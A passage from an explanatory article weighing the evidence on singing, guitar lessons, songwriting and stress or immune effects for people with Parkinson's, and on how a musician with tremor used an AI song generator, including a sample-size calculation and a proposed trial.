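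A choir also provides company, so a good trial has to separate the effect of singing from the effect of being in a group. Butala, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Parkinsonics*, randomly assigned 32 people to a weekly choir or a weekly discussion group for 12 weeks, then swapped the groups; 26 people finished. Emotional well-being improved by 12.7 points on a 100-point scale between the start and week 24, but by then everyone had done both activities. After the first 12 weeks, the choir group had gained 12.9 points more than the discussion group on questions about communication. This is the trial's most direct evidence for singing itself, though the groups differed in age, sex and loudness at the start.

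Quality of life is hard to measure in these studies. Irons and Sheffield point out that the usual Parkinson's questionnaires cover medical difficulties and may not measure positive emotions, motivation or a sense of purpose. Smith wanted to leave his sons a record of his music, and he could have done that without changing his score on these questionnaires.

### Guitar lessons and songwriting

*GuitarPD* (Bastepe-Gray, Wainwright and colleagues, 2022), a small trial, used the instrument closest to Smith's. It randomly assigned 26 people to start group guitar lessons immediately or after six weeks. The lessons took place twice a week for six weeks and covered simple tunes such as "Twinkle Twinkle Little Star" on nylon-string guitars. Participants' depression scores fell by an average of 3 points on a scale that goes up to 63.

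The waiting group's movement scores improved from 36.8 to 23.8 (lower is better) before they had a single lesson. Bastepe-Gray and colleagues suggest that they may have been looking forward to the classes or taken cues from the others. In a study without a waiting group, researchers could easily credit a similar improvement to the guitar lessons. Mood did not improve during the wait, so the evidence that the lessons helped mood is somewhat stronger.

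The trial was too small to detect a moderate effect reliably. For a simple comparison of two groups, the number of people needed in each is about:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the size of the effect, 1.96 comes from the usual 5 percent threshold for significance, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. A moderate effect of 0.5 requires about 63 people in each group. With 13 in each, as in GuitarPD, the effect would have to be about 1.1, larger than any in the table.

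The trial's participants had not recently taken guitar lessons, and one complained of learning only one chord. Any chord was progress for a beginner, but Smith was comparing himself with his three decades of playing. The trial suggests that some people with Parkinson's can enjoy taking up the guitar, but it offers little evidence about how an experienced player copes with losing the ability to play.

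There is even less evidence for songwriting. Hersh and colleagues ran a ten-week singing and songwriting group for four people with Parkinson's and their spouses. In interviews, participants said writing lyrics let them express themselves and do something new. Han and colleagues gave nine people six individual sessions that included improvising and making songs, and found lower depression scores two weeks and six months later. Neither study had a comparison group, and Han's sessions also included breathing and voice exercises.

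Smith's belief that music has helped him is reasonable, because he is describing his own life. But the trials don't show that creative work generally relieves depression or anxiety in people with Parkinson's, and it isn't a substitute for treatment of either.

### Stress hormones and the immune system

Claims about immunity have even weaker support. Much of the research measures cortisol, a stress hormone that can suppress immune activity. In *Group singing and its effect on cortisol, alpha amylase, oxytocin*, Mallik, Raessi and colleagues (2025) took saliva from 14 choir members with Parkinson's before and after each of three sessions. Cortisol fell significantly only in the last session, which had usable samples from eight people. Cortisol also falls naturally during the day, and the study had no comparison group to show how much of the drop came from singing.

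In *The Effects of Group Therapeutic Singing on Cortisol and Motor Symptoms*, Stegemöller, Zaman and colleagues (2021) studied 25 people with Parkinson's and found no significant change in cortisol or movement after an hour of singing.

The best-known immune result comes from choirs for people affected by cancer. In *Singing modulates mood, stress, cortisol, cytokine and neuropeptide activity in cancer patients*, Fancourt, Williamon and colleagues (2016) tested 193 patients and carers in Wales before and after one rehearsal. Levels of several cytokines, proteins that immune cells use as signals, rose. Some cytokines promote inflammation and others reduce it, so a rise in both kinds over an hour doesn't show that anyone became healthier.

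Studies of s-IgA, an antibody in saliva, have had conflicting results. *Music, mental health, and immunity*, a 2021 review, cites research in which s-IgA rose more in people who played and sang than in those who only listened. But in *Possible benefits of singing to the mental and physical condition*, a 2014 study of 44 older people, s-IgA fell after singing. None of these studies shows that making music protects people with Parkinson's from infection.

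### Generative music tools for disabled people

Researchers have begun to study how disabled people use generative music tools, but two papers from 2026 concern deaf and hard-of-hearing people rather than people with Parkinson's, such as Smith. *From Daily Song to Daily Self* (2026) is about reflective songwriting. *Designing a Generative AI-Assisted Music Psychotherapy Tool for Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Individuals* (Hong, 2026) describes a tool that combines songwriting with a conversational agent, software that users address in ordinary language.

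A deaf songwriter may type and click easily but be unable to hear whether the chords suit the tune, while Smith could judge every chord by ear but had trouble using his hands. Results from deaf songwriters therefore can't show how well a generator would work for musicians with Parkinson's, or vice versa. There may be other studies, including some with people who have Parkinson's.

A useful test of AI music tools for people with tremor would count taps and clicks. At ten per attempt, 150 attempts would take 1,500. Dictating prompts would save typing, but speech recognition may struggle with a soft, breathy voice. Researchers would need to test people both when their medication is working and when it has worn off.

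The test should also measure how much control participants have. A participant could describe the song they want before starting, then rate how closely each result matches it. Otherwise, researchers might count a pleasant song as a success even if the participant had given up on the one they had in mind.

Some patients receive AI-assisted songs without operating the software. The Songs of Love Foundation, a charity that writes personal songs for sick children, wanted to do the same for older adults with memory loss. Its founder, John Beltzer, said in NPR's *Songs of Love writes personalized music for kids* (2025) that too few songwriters could write convincingly in styles such as swing and doo-wop. He approached Suno, which gave the charity's contributors free access. This may bring music to many more patients, but the songwriters do the creative work.

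### Who could copy Smith's method?

Li and colleagues cite an estimate that about 8 million people had Parkinson's in 2021. Many of them could type a prompt and get a song, but far fewer could use the software as Smith did, to reproduce music he had already imagined.

The first requirement is a voice that can carry a tune. A quiet voice may be enough, since a phone can record a hum from a few centimetres away. Someone who can't hold a pitch would have to enter the notes another way or ask a friend to sing them.

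Musical judgement is harder to replace. A beginner without Smith's trained ear might happily accept the fifth attempt, which is a good outcome for a hobby but doesn't give them the control Smith had.

Making 150 attempts also takes energy and concentration, and Parkinson's can reduce both. One participant in GuitarPD, whose thinking declined during the trial, felt unable to keep up with the class. A generator lets people work at their own pace, but it lacks a music therapist's ability to notice when they are tired and help them decide which of forty versions was best.

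A songwriter can make a demo with just a phone, a subscription and time, but turning it into a record like Smith's takes a studio, a producer and a band. Few songwriters with Parkinson's have Smith's contacts or could get Jerry Douglas to play on their record. They could hire local players for much less, or keep the demo for their families, which may be enough for a parent who wants to leave songs to a child.

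### Smith's appeal to AI companies

Hasnath reports no reply from Suno or Udio to Smith's call for AI companies to "step up" and work with health professionals and music therapists. Suno helped Songs of Love before Smith made that call. ElevenLabs has worked with a speech therapist on Darling's voice, but that project also began before the call and had a different purpose.

A company could answer the appeal by funding a trial run by independent researchers. The participants would be people with Parkinson's who used to write songs on an instrument. Half would work with a music therapist and a song generator, and half with a therapist who played chords on request. With about 63 people in each group, the researchers would have a good chance of detecting a moderate difference in mood, the number of songs finished, or how closely those songs matched what the writers had imagined. Both groups would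 have a therapist's attention, so any difference would be easier to attribute to the software.
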